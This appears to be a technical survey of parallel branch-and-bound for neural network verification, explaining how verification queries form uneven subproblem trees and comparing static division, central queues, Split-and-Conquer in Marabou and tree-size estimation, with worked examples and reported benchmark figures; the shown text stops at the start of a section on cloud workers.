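# Load balancing and work stealing in parallel branch-and-bound for neural network verification

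## How a verification query becomes a tree of subproblems

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Testing can't prove this for a set such as "this photograph, with every pixel free to change by one percent", which contains far too many images to try. A *complete* verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. Many complete verifiers use branch-and-bound, a method from mathematical optimization. When a problem is too hard to solve directly, the verifier splits it into two easier ones, and splits those again if necessary. The splits form a tree, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of nodes. Several processors can search different parts of the tree at once, but nobody knows beforehand how large any part will become. Load balancing means keeping all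 the processors busy despite this. One way to do it is work stealing, in which an idle processor takes work from a busy one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT in the top three places. All three search such trees, combining branch-and-bound with fast computation on a graphics processor (GPU).

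### The query

The networks considered here have layers of neurons. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the result z. The last layer usually has no ReLU. When z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. Verification is difficult because neurons can switch between these two phases as the input changes. If every neuron's phase is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input.

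A query pairs one network with one property to prove or refute over a set of inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) uses the standard form, in which the property is that f(x) > 0 for every allowed input x, and f(x) is a single number called the margin. Suppose the network classifies images and the property is that no small change to a certain picture turns "cat" into "dog". Then f is the cat score minus the dog score, and since subtraction is linear, the verifier can add it to the network as a last layer. A counterexample is an allowed input where the margin is zero or negative.

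Some of the literature uses terms from logic. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calls a query satisfiable when a counterexample exists and unsatisfiable when there is none, so an "unsatisfiable" result means the property holds.

The answer to a verification query depends on the sign of the smallest margin in the input set (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*). Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. A lower bound on the margin is much easier to compute, and branch-and-bound combines many such bounds into an exact answer.

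### The loop

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) presented branch and bound as generic pseudocode. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan et al., 2019) showed that its family of branch-and-bound algorithms includes earlier verifiers as special cases. A subproblem is the query restricted by a list of splits.

1. Choose an open subproblem, meaning one that the verifier has created but has neither closed nor split. At the start there is only one, the whole query.
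2. Bound it: compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the subproblem.
3. If the bound is positive, close the subproblem. It cannot contain a counterexample.
4. If not, run the real network on a suspicious input from the subproblem. If the margin there is not positive, the input is a counterexample, and the run is over.
5. Otherwise split the subproblem in two, add both halves to the open subproblems, and go back to step 1.

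A negative bound in step 3 is inconclusive because the verifier computes it on a simplified network with a wider range of outputs than the real one. The real network may still satisfy the property, so step 4 is needed. In practice, verifiers tend to bound both halves right after the split, so the stored open subproblems are those already found to have a negative bound.

Step 1 does not specify the search order. De Palma and colleagues describe a well-known verifier, BaBSR, that always takes the subproblem with the lowest bound; others take subproblems in the order they arrive.

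### A query that one split settles

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 receives x, neuron 2 receives 2x − 1, and the margin is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.25.

The smallest margin is in fact 0.25, so the property holds. The verifier starts from ranges. The sum in neuron 1 lies between −1 and 1 and the sum in neuron 2 between −3 and 1. Both ranges contain zero in their interior, so each neuron could be in either phase; such neurons are called unstable. The verifier replaces them by straight lines. Below ReLU(x) it can put any line αx with a slope α from 0 to 1. ReLU(2x − 1) enters with a minus sign and therefore needs a line above it, and the line that joins the two ends of its graph is (x + 1)/2. Together:

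f(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25.

The best slope, α = 1/2, cancels x and leaves a lower bound of −0.25, which is too low to prove the property. The candidate counterexample is x = 0, but the true margin there is 0.25, so the property holds at that input. The upper line is 0.5 above neuron 2's true output at x = 0, so the verifier splits on neuron 2.

| Subproblem | Output of neuron 2 | Best α | Lower bound as a function of x | Smallest value |
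|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query | at most (x + 1)/2 | 1/2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neuron 2 active | exactly 2x − 1 | 1 | 1.25 − x | 0.25 |
| Neuron 2 inactive | exactly 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both halves close, which completes the proof with a tree of three nodes. The best slope for neuron 1 differs in every row, even though the split was on neuron 2. If the constant in f were −0.1 instead of 0.25, the first bound would be −0.6 and the real margin at x = 0 would be −0.1. The point x = 0 would then be a counterexample, and the run would end without any split.

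### Splitting on a neuron or on an input

The example uses a ReLU split, in which one subproblem assumes that a neuron is active and the other that it is inactive. An input split instead cuts the range of one input variable. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) gives the case of an input between −2 and 1, which is split at −0.5 into two subproblems. An input split fixes neurons only indirectly, by narrowing their ranges until some can have only one phase. In the small network above, cutting the range of x at 0 and recomputing the ranges of both neurons would also have settled the query.

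Whether input or ReLU splits work better depends mostly on the number of inputs. Wu and colleagues found input splits adequate for the ACAS Xu networks, small aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with five inputs, but not for image networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, where narrowing the range of one pixel fixes hardly any neurons as active or inactive. ReLU splits allowed Bunel and colleagues to handle convolutional image networks on which earlier methods often failed. PyRAT uses both, according to Ladner and colleagues, splitting inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

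ReLU splits also limit the size of the tree. With N unstable neurons there are at most 2^N combinations of phases, and in each of them the network is linear and the answer exact. No verifier could visit 2^N leaves for a realistic N, and Wang and colleagues remark that runs mostly finish or time out long before all the unstable neurons have a fixed phase. The number of splits a run makes depends heavily on which neurons it chooses. On a small image network called Base, their verifier needed about 510,000 branches per query on average when it chose neurons with BaBSR's scoring rule, and about 208,000 with a rule that tries out a few good candidates by bounding them first.

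### Linear programming and bound propagation

Bounding takes nearly all the computing time, and verifiers do it in two main ways.

Linear programming (LP) is the older bounding method. For an unstable neuron whose sum z lies between l and u, the verifier requires that the output be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). These three lines enclose a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The rest of the network is already linear, so minimizing the margin becomes a linear program, and a general-purpose CPU solver can find its exact minimum. A ReLU split adds one more constraint. The solver also returns the input at which the minimum occurs, which is a natural candidate for the counterexample test. But each subproblem requires solving another linear program, and these solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU.

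Linear bound propagation is what the worked example used. It keeps a single line below each unstable neuron and a single line above, and carries the resulting inequality backwards from the output to the input, layer by layer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, write the result as a product of matrices. For a network with three layers of weights it is

f(x) ≥ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + b,

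where the W are the network's own weights, each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the chosen lines, and b collects the constants. The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum over a box of inputs needs no solver. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, spell out, one takes the lower end of the range for each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for each with a negative one. GPUs are built for matrix products of this kind, and Li and colleagues speak of tens of thousands of subproblems in one go.

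Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any point. Splits are harder to handle. Suppose the verifier had split on neuron 1 in the small network. In the active half, where x ≥ 0, neuron 1 outputs exactly x, and the inequality becomes f(x) ≥ x/2 − 0.25. Plain propagation fixes the neuron's phase but ignores the condition x ≥ 0, so it minimizes this bound over the original input range and gets −0.75, at x = −1. That is worse than the bound before the split, and it occurs at a point outside the active half.

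To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a second set of parameters, β, one for each split. The verifier subtracts βx from the right-hand side. The bound remains valid for any β ≥ 0 because x ≥ 0 in this half, and with β = 1/2 it recovers to −0.25. They prove that with the best α and β, and the same neuron ranges, propagation reaches exactly the LP optimum. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this the key innovation because the verifier no longer has to solve a linear program at each leaf.

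The β parameters also fix a completeness problem. Two splits can contradict each other, for instance when they fix one neuron as active and another as inactive but no input satisfies both. The resulting subproblem is empty and should close, but propagation without β cannot detect the contradiction. Xu and colleagues therefore used an LP solver as a fallback, and in their experiments they called it once 12,000 subproblems were open. With β, optimization raises the bound of an empty subproblem without limit, so the subproblem closes like any other.

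The time spent on each branch differs greatly between verifiers. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues on Base, the LP-based BaBSR averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,020 branches per query, or over two seconds per branch. Their own verifier, with the same scoring rule, averaged 226 seconds and 510,000 branches, or less than half a millisecond per branch. The ratio is rough, since the LP figures come from other researchers' experiments and both averages include queries that hit the one-hour limit. Even so, a work-sharing scheme that suits two-second tasks may be useless for tasks thousands of times shorter.

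### What a subproblem contains

A subproblem's data is small compared with the work it can create. A subproblem is defined either by a list of split neurons and their phases or by a reduced input box. The verifier also stores the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's sum, the parameters α and β, and the bound on the margin. All subproblems share the same network weights, so these are not moved with a subproblem.

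Only the list is necessary, because a verifier with the network and the original query can recompute the rest. The other items save time. Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 are valid, so a child can start from its parent's optimized values and needs only a few more steps.

A split on one neuron can narrow the ranges of many others, but recomputing them all is slow. Wang and colleagues compute the ranges once, at the root, and afterwards update only the neuron just split. This gives looser bounds, but they found that the time saved more than outweighs this on most networks. In the small example, after the split on neuron 1, the bound for the active half stays at −0.25 as long as neuron 2 keeps its old range of −3 to 1. With the correct range for x ≥ 0, which is −1 to 1, the upper line becomes x, the bound rises to 0.25 and the subproblem closes. The split on neuron 2 required no such update.

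No subproblem needs a result from any other, so the two halves of a split can run on separate machines that don't communicate until one of them has an answer. In principle, this makes the search easy to run in parallel.

### Proof, refutation and speedup

The order in which a verifier visits subproblems hardly matters when the property holds, because a proof has to close every leaf of the tree. Order can matter a great deal when the property is false, because the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example, in which a negative bound signals a possible violation. The original problem has a bound of −2.1, which is a false alarm, and both of its halves also give false alarms. Of the four subproblems at the next level, two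 close at 0.4, one gives another false alarm at −0.3, and the one at −1.4 contains a real counterexample. Exploring the half more likely to contain a counterexample first saves two of these four visits. Across 690 queries, the paper's tool Oliva, which ranks subproblems in this way, was up to 80 times faster than existing verifiers, with the gains concentrated in queries that turned out to be false.

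Many runs time out before finding a proof or a counterexample. The competition gives zero points for a timeout and ten for either a proof or a valid counterexample.

A worker is any thread, process, GPU or machine that processes subproblems independently. Speedup is the running time with one worker divided by the running time with p workers, and parallel efficiency is the speedup divided by p. Both are meaningful mainly for proofs, where the total work is roughly the same regardless of the number of workers. In a refutation, a second worker may find a counterexample that the first would have reached much later, giving a speedup far above 2, or it may give no speedup.

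Wu and colleagues illustrate efficiency with a hypothetical case. One split produces subproblems that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another produces subproblems that take 150 and 160. A single worker needs 310 seconds either way. Two workers, with one subproblem each, need 300 seconds after the uneven split, a speedup of 1.03 and an efficiency of 52 percent. After the even split they need 160 seconds, and the efficiency is 97 percent.

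## Why subtrees differ so much in size and what that does to a fixed division of work

Together, the two halves of a split cover the same inputs as the original subproblem, but one half can take far longer than the other. Wu and colleagues found that for many possible splits, one or both halves took about as long as the original or longer. A verifier that gives each worker a fixed set of subtrees at the start can therefore end up with one busy worker and several idle ones.

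### How one split makes an easy half and a hard half

In the small network of the previous section, neuron 1 receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, and neuron 2 receives 2x − 1. Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 1 and then recomputes the range of neuron 2. In the inactive half, x is at most 0, so 2x − 1 is at most −1 and neuron 2 must be inactive too. No unstable neuron remains there, so the bound is exact. In the active half, x is at least 0, so 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1 and neuron 2 is still unstable.

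The effect is larger in a real network, where a neuron in an early layer feeds many later ones. Fixing it one way may stabilize many of them, while fixing it the other way may stabilize almost none. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other. If 20 other neurons were unstable before the split, 11 would remain unstable in the first half and 19 in the second, so the halves would have at most 2^11 = 2,048 and 2^19 = 524,288 leaves, a ratio of 256. If the split fixed five neurons in each half instead, each half would have at most 32,768 leaves, and the combined limit would be about an eighth as large. Real trees stay far below these limits, but a modest difference in fixed neurons can still cause a large difference in work.

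Davis and colleagues use this idea to choose splits in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. If a split fixes m neurons in one half and n in the other, its score is mn/(m + n + 1). A split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. A split that fixes none in one half scores 0.

Some verifiers compute the neuron ranges only at the root, as Wang and colleagues do, so their splits stabilize few other neurons. In these verifiers, the imbalance appears in the margin bound, which a split may raise above zero at once in one half but hardly change in the other. Subtree size also depends on the true margin. If it is large, even a loose bound is positive and the subtree ends early, but a margin barely above zero requires an almost exact bound, which takes many more splits.

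### Polarity

Counting fixed neurons requires trying the split first. Wu and colleagues propose a cheaper indicator, called polarity, which needs only the range of the neuron's own input. For a ReLU whose input lies between a and b, with a below 0 and b above 0, the polarity is

p = (a + b)/(b − a).

The value of p runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the range is symmetric around zero. The active side's share of the range is b/(b − a), which equals (1 + p)/2.

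| Input range | Polarity | Share of the range on the active side |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 to 18 | 0.8 | 90% |
| −3 to 1 (neuron 2 above) | −0.5 | 25% |

For the lopsided neuron with the range −2 to 18, the active half excludes only a tenth of the range, so it is nearly the same problem as before the split. In the inactive half, the neuron's output is fixed at 0, when before it could have been anything from 0 to 18. Wu and colleagues therefore expect the inactive half to be much easier. Their verifier takes the first 5 percent of the unfixed ReLUs and splits on the one with polarity closest to 0. They favor early layers because more neurons depend on them.

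Polarity is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for anything downstream of the neuron. In the small network, neuron 1 has a polarity of exactly 0, yet fixing it as inactive settles neuron 2, while fixing it as active does not.

Some lopsided neurons can be removed before the search starts. Wu and colleagues temporarily fix each unstable neuron in the phase with the narrower range and run the solver for two seconds. If the solver proves that this phase contains no counterexample, the neuron can be fixed in the other phase and the search never has to split on it. The trials are independent, so they run well in parallel. Used alone, this preprocessing helped only on properties that hold, and allowing more than eight seconds per neuron brought no further gain.

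### Measured trees

Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, published some of the few measurements of how uneven a single verification tree is. They verified ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks serially, using input splits and linear programming, and plotted how many branches of each length the search produced. They chose which input range to halve using estimates based on shadow prices, which are the rates at which an optimal value changes when a constraint moves.

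Properties 1 to 4 each apply to dozens of networks, so their averages mix different trees. The other six cover one network each, and the runs for four of them (properties 5, 6, 9 and 10) ended in a complete proof. The run for property 6 had to cover two separate boxes of inputs, so its figures combine two trees. The other three runs each grew a single tree. In the table, the leaf counts and the even depths are calculated from the node counts, since a binary tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves.

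| Property | Nodes | Leaves | Depth if all branches were equally long | Measured depth, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 369 | 185 | 7.5 | 9.25 ± 2.79 |
| 9 | 737 | 369 | 8.5 | 9.09 ± 1.47 |
| 10 | 63 | 32 | 5.0 | 5.34 ± 0.89 |

The tree for property 10 is close to even. For property 5, depths within one standard deviation of the mean range from about 6.5 to 12 levels. If a verifier cut that tree at level 6 and handed out the pieces, some would be single nodes, while a piece whose branches all continued to level 12 would have 127 nodes. The spread for property 8 was much larger, 18.33 ± 10.05, but that run was a depth-first search that stopped at a counterexample, so the figure describes an unfinished tree.

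These trees are tiny by current standards. Newer papers report much larger ones, but they give only the size of the whole tree for each query, not the sizes of its subtrees. Zhang and colleagues plotted tree sizes for their 690 queries, and more than half of the trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. They adjusted the size of the allowed image change until each query needed at least one split, so the easiest queries are missing.

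*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reports a far wider spread. On the CIFAR-10 Base image network, with the BaBSR scoring rule, the median query needed 52 branches and the mean was 63,474, so the easier half of the queries accounted for less than 0.05 percent of all branches. About 5 percent of the queries timed out, so the true mean would be higher. The paper's own scoring rule did not remove the skew. On the Wide network, it lowered the median from 5 branches to 4 but raised the mean from 33,533 to 52,884, because a few queries grew very large trees.

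A subtree is itself a query with extra restrictions, so a similar skew among the subtrees of one hard query is plausible. The figures from Li, Song and Li do not test this, and the 2019 measurements suggest that the skew varies a lot between properties.

### Eight subtrees on four workers

Suppose a verifier with four workers makes seven splits and obtains eight subtrees. The subtrees take 200, 40, 20, 10, 10, 8, 7 and 5 seconds to finish, or 300 seconds in all. The property holds, so the verifier has to close every subtree. The example ignores the time spent making the seven splits and sending the subtrees to workers.

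With perfectly even loads, each worker would be busy for 75 seconds. The simplest static division gives each worker two subtrees in the order listed, and the first worker then needs 240 seconds. If the verifier somehow knew all eight times in advance, it could give the largest subtree a worker of its own and spread the rest:

| Division | Load of each worker (seconds) | Finishing time | Speedup | Efficiency |
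|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two each, in order | 240, 30, 18, 12 | 240 | 1.25 | 31% |
| Best possible | 200, 40, 30, 30 | 200 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Perfectly even (impossible here) | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 4 | 100% |

No assignment can finish in under 200 seconds, because one worker has to process the 200-second subtree and cannot pass any of it on. In the best division, the other three workers finish after 40, 30 and 30 seconds, then wait for a combined 500 seconds, which is more than the 300 seconds of useful work.

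In general, the finishing time of a static division is the largest load, meaning the total time of all the subtrees on the busiest worker. So

speedup = total work / largest load

efficiency = total work / (number of workers × largest load).

The best division above has an efficiency of 300/(4 × 200) = 37.5 percent. One worker must process the whole of the largest subtree, so with any number of workers the speedup cannot exceed the total work divided by that subtree's time, which here is 300/200 = 1.5. Two workers reach this limit, with loads of 200 and 100 seconds. A hundred workers would also take 200 seconds, at an efficiency of 1.5 percent.

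Similar waiting occurs in a verifier that does not search a tree. In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) compute the set of possible outputs from the corners of geometric shapes. They ran one ACAS Xu query on 1 to 32 parallel processes, and the speedup fell short of the ideal even though their program used a pool that started a new task whenever a thread became free. They attribute the shortfall to imbalance, with some threads waiting for others to finish.

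### Why more pieces help only up to a point

An obvious remedy is to cut the tree into many more pieces than there are workers and assign them at random, so that each worker's large and small pieces tend to average out. If each worker gets k pieces, its load typically differs from the average load by a fraction of about σ/(μ√k), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of piece size. When σ equals μ, 100 pieces per worker reduce the deviation to about 10 percent.

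This stops working when one piece holds a large share of the total work. In the example, the verifier could cut the seven smaller subtrees into thousands of pieces and the run would still take 200 seconds. Only cuts inside the large subtree help, and how much they help depends on how evenly they divide it. Splitting it into two subtrees of 100 seconds each could let the four workers finish in 100 seconds, at 75 percent efficiency. If the split gave subtrees of 190 and 10 seconds, the workers would need 190 seconds.

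If every split inside the large subtree leaves 90 percent of the work on one side, the largest piece still takes 77 seconds after nine levels of splitting and drops below the ideal 75 seconds only after ten. Cutting the whole subtree to that depth could produce as many as 1,024 pieces, most of them very small. With even splits, two levels and four pieces would be enough.

Splitting a subtree can also increase the total work. Wu and colleagues sometimes found that both halves were nearly as hard as the original. In that case, the 200-second subtree might become two subtrees of 190 seconds each. The four workers would then finish in 190 seconds, but the total work would rise from 300 seconds to 480. Splitting in advance may also divide subproblems that the verifier could have closed right away. Handing over each piece takes time too, which matters most for verifiers that bound a subproblem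 in less than a millisecond.

It is therefore better to split only the pieces that turn out to be large. Split-and-Conquer, the method of Wu and colleagues, splits a piece again when solving it exceeds a time limit. Work stealing lets idle workers take parts of a large subtree during the run.

### Estimating a subtree before searching it

A static division would do much better if the verifier could predict which subtrees are large. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the efficiency of backtrack programs*, introduced the classic way to estimate a search tree's size without visiting all of it. The method starts at the root and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen child until it reaches a leaf, noting the number of children n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on at each step. As *Approximating the Chromatic Polynomial* (2016) sets out, the estimated number of nodes is

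1 + n₁ + n₁n₂ + n₁n₂n₃ + …

Every non-leaf node in a verifier's tree has two children, so a random descent that ends at depth d gives an estimated tree size of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^d = 2^(d+1) − 1. This is exact if every branch has the same length. The estimate is also correct on average for an uneven tree. A random descent reaches a given node at depth k with probability 1/2^k and counts it as 2^k nodes when it does, so each node contributes exactly 1 on average.

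A load balancer most needs an estimate when the tree is skewed, but those are the trees on which estimates can vary most. For example, a tree of depth 20 has 41 nodes if every split closes one half at once and leaves the other open, until the last split closes both. Half of all descents end at depth 1 and give an estimate of 3, and fifteen out of sixteen give 31 or less. About one in 524,000 reaches the bottom and gives an estimate of over two million. These rare results bring the average up to 41, so a few dozen descents will usually give a number that is much too low. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025), which deals with tools for checking programs, also reports that the variance on skewed trees can be exponentially large even when there are few leaves.

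*State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* addresses this problem with stochastic enumeration, which follows several nodes at once. The method keeps all the children at the next level if there are at most B of them, and otherwise keeps a random B. In the 41-node tree, B = 2 is enough for an exact count. If a level has more than B nodes, the method has to drop some of them and may miss a very large subtree below. *Estimating the number of nodes and paths in a DAG* (2026) traces a related idea to Paul Purdom, who in 1978 proposed sometimes following two children instead of one. His analysis suggested examining each level about equally often, down to where most of the nodes are.

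Another variant, Chen's method, groups subtrees that are likely to be similar and follows one representative of each group. *On the Representation of Partially Specified Implementations* (2019) applies it to the search for fast GPU programs, grouping subtrees by their depth and the number of choices left. The paper's estimates came from either 1,000 rounds of Chen's method or 100,000 of Knuth's, whichever gave the better confidence interval. A verifier could group subtrees by the number of splits so far and the number of unstable neurons. But each step of a descent would require bounding a subproblem, so 100,000 descents could take more computation than the average search on CIFAR-10 Base. None of these sampling papers tests an estimator on a verifier's tree.

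Verifiers already have some information about each subproblem, such as its current bound and how much the last split improved it. As a rough model, suppose the bound is −0.6 and every further split raises it by 0.1. The subtree then needs six more levels to bring the bound to zero, and has 64 leaves. If each split raises the bound by only 0.05, it needs twelve levels and has 4,096 leaves. In this example, misjudging the improvement per split by a factor of two changes the predicted size by a factor of 64. Zhang and colleagues combine a subproblem's bound with its depth, but they do so to judge where a counterexample is likely, not to predict the subtree's size.

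The scores that verifiers use to choose splits can also mislead. Li, Song and Li compare two neurons that influence the output equally, one with the range −2 to 18 and the other with the range −4 to 4. A score based on width favors the first. But at the false counterexample in their illustration, the straight line above the first ReLU is 1.0 too high and the line above the second is 2.0 too high, so splitting on the second removes twice the error. Small changes to a score can also change the size of the tree greatly. Their score counts only the error of the upper line. When they added the error of the lower line, the average number of branches on CIFAR-10 Base, over queries that both versions solved, rose from 578 to 43,855. An estimate of a subtree's size therefore holds only for the scoring rule used to build the tree.

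Davis and colleagues get better information by trying out splits before choosing one. In Marabou, they preselect ten neurons and simulate two levels of splitting for each, but only near the top of the tree. On one hard query, the simulations took 7 seconds and cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66. On an easy query, the simulations took 2.17 seconds and raised the total from 0.22 seconds to 2.48.

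## Central queues and master-worker designs

A verifier can share out work without predicting subtree sizes by keeping the open pieces of a query in one queue and letting each worker take a new piece whenever it finishes one. Workers that get small pieces process more of them. This is the simplest form of dynamic load balancing, the moving of work between workers during the search. When the workers are separate processes or machines, one process usually keeps the queue, hands out pieces and collects results, a design called master-worker.

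A central queue alone does not split large subtrees. In the eight-subtree example, where one subtree takes 200 seconds and the other seven take 100 seconds in total, four workers sharing a queue would still need 200 seconds. The solver also needs a rule for splitting large subtrees after a worker has started on them.

### Split-and-Conquer

Split-and-Conquer, which Wu and colleagues built into Marabou, uses a time limit for this:

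1. Divide the query into N₀ pieces and put them in the queue, each with a time budget T₀.
2. Each free worker takes the next piece and runs the ordinary solver on it until the budget runs out.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, the whole run ends. If it proves the property on that piece, the worker moves on to the next one.
4. If the solver runs out of time, the worker divides the piece into N smaller ones and adds them to the queue, with the old budget multiplied by a factor F.
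5. Once the queue is empty and no worker is still running, the property holds.

In the main experiments, N₀ was the number of processors, N was 4, F was 1.5, and T₀, in seconds, was a tenth of the network's size. A short budget or a large N makes the method split more, and an unlimited budget turns the method into a queue of fixed pieces.

The solver starts each new piece from scratch, so a call that times out reveals only that the piece was large. To see how much time this wastes in the example of the eight subtrees, suppose the 200-second subtree divides into pieces of 80, 60, 40 and 20 seconds, all later divisions are even, and dividing takes no time and leaves the total work unchanged.

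With an initial budget of 50 seconds, one worker times out on the large subtree. By then the other three have finished everything else. The subtree is split into four pieces with a budget of 75 seconds each. Three of them finish, but the fourth needs 80 seconds and times out. It is split into four parts that take 20 seconds each, and the run ends after 145 seconds.

| Initial budget | Work thrown away (worker-seconds) | Waiting (worker-seconds) | Finishing time | Speedup |
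|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 500 | 200 s | 1.5 |
| 50 s | 125 | 155 | 145 s | 2.1 |
| 25 s | 162.5 | 15.5 | 119.5 s | 2.5 |

With the 25-second budget, the workers discard the most work but still finish soonest, because they hardly ever wait. If the budget were shortened further, the time lost to failed calls would eventually exceed the waiting time saved.

### Few failed calls can still waste much of the time

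Wu and colleagues prove that when the property holds, fewer than 1/N of the solver calls time out. The argument is a count. Let k be the number of calls that time out. Every call works on a piece that came either from the initial division, which produced N₀ pieces, or from the division of a timed-out piece, which produced N. The total number of calls is therefore N₀ + Nk, and the share that time out is

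k / (N₀ + Nk) < 1/N.

Their own version counts the original query as one more timed-out call, so it also requires N to be at most N₀. The property has to hold because a counterexample ends the run with pieces still in the queue, and the count is then no longer correct.

With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls can time out. In the example, 2 of 16 calls time out with the 50-second budget and 5 of 28 with the 25-second budget. But these calls use 29 and 35 percent of the computing time, respectively, because each one runs for its whole budget, while a successful call may finish almost at once.

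How large can the wasted share become? Suppose every call times out for many rounds, and then every call in the next round succeeds after using a fraction x of its budget. With N = 4 and F = 1.5, each round has four times as many calls as the last, each with 1.5 times the budget, so its total budget is six times as large. If the final round has total budget B, the failed rounds used B/6 + B/36 + …, which approaches B/5. The successful calls used xB. The wasted share of the time is then

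(1/5) / (1/5 + x) = 1/(1 + 5x).

| Fraction of budget used by the successful calls | Calls that time out | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | just under 25% | 17% |
| 50% | just under 25% | 29% |
| 10% | just under 25% | 67% |
| 1% | just under 25% | 95% |

The waste in the bottom rows is less serious than it looks. If the splits divide the work evenly and don't change the total, x is at least 1/6, because the calls in the last failed round had more work than their budgets allowed. The waste then stays below 55 percent. It can exceed that only when the splits made the query much easier, and in that case the run may be fast despite the waste.

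### The eight-core experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 680 queries, with eight cores and a one-hour limit per query. The baseline was Marabou's sequential solver on one core. The queries covered the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers and two kinds of image network. The TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from 128 or 2,048 pixels, and the MNIST networks recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels.

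| Queries | Solved by sequential Marabou | Divided, input splits | Divided, ReLU splits | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| TinyTaxiNet (200) | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| MNIST (300) | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |
| All (680) | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 |

The best combination used input splits on ACAS Xu and ReLU splits on the images. It also fixed the phases of some neurons through short trial runs before the search and used polarity to decide which phase to try first. Neurify, a competing parallel verifier, solved 533 problems.

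On the image networks, eight cores with input splitting did worse than one core without it. Narrowing the range of a single pixel barely changes the problem, so the workers keep timing out and starting again. Input splitting did worse only on proofs, which need every piece to finish. On MNIST, it proved 78 properties, compared with 140 for the sequential solver, but found 19 counterexamples, compared with 11.

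The number of solved queries is a poor measure of speedup. But for ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, the sequential solver and the input-splitting version both solved all 45 queries, so their times can be compared. Over the 42 proofs for each property, total time fell from 18,254 to 4,900 seconds for property 3 and from 6,689 to 1,468 seconds for property 4. These are speedups of 3.7 and 4.6 on eight cores, or efficiencies of 47 and 57 percent. The speedups do not measure load balancing alone, since dividing a query also changes which splits the solver makes.

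### A contrary result on the same networks

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares plain Marabou with its divide-and-conquer mode on the same two properties, using four cores. The divide-and-conquer mode was much slower, taking 111,880 seconds on property 3, against 19,466 for plain Marabou, and 25,110 seconds on property 4, against 8,470. A few queries account for much of the difference. On property 3, the divide-and-conquer mode took more than two hours on three networks, and more than ten hours on one of them, while plain Marabou never took more than two hours.

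| Total for 45 networks (seconds) | Plain, Tran and colleagues | Plain, Wu and colleagues | Divided, Tran and colleagues (4 cores) | Divided, Wu and colleagues (8 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3 | 19,466 | 18,263 | 111,880 | 4,910 |
| Property 4 | 8,470 | 6,694 | 25,110 | 1,479 |

The plain solver's times roughly agree, so a slower computer can't explain the gap. The divided versions differ by factors of 23 and 17, and twice as many cores should account for a factor of about two. The rest probably comes from the settings or the version of the program. Wu and colleagues mention that an earlier Marabou splitting rule sampled the network repeatedly, which took a lot of computation, and they chose their own parameters by searching over a small subset of the benchmarks. Neither experiment isolates the cause, but together they show that the same basic scheme can give a fourfold speedup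 or a sixfold slowdown on similar queries.

Marabou has kept the method. By default, the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) splits on inputs when there are ten or fewer, and on neurons otherwise. It also adds a portfolio mode, in which every worker attempts the whole query with a different random seed. At that time, Marabou could not produce a checkable proof certificate when it ran in parallel.

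### Up to 1,000 cloud workers

Wu and colleagues rewrote Split-and-Conquer to run on more than one machine, using gg, a platform that runs many short programs on a cloud service. Each task runs the solver on one piece of the problem for a limited time and returns either a result or a description of new tasks. They ran it on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for short jobs, with 4 to 1,000 workers.

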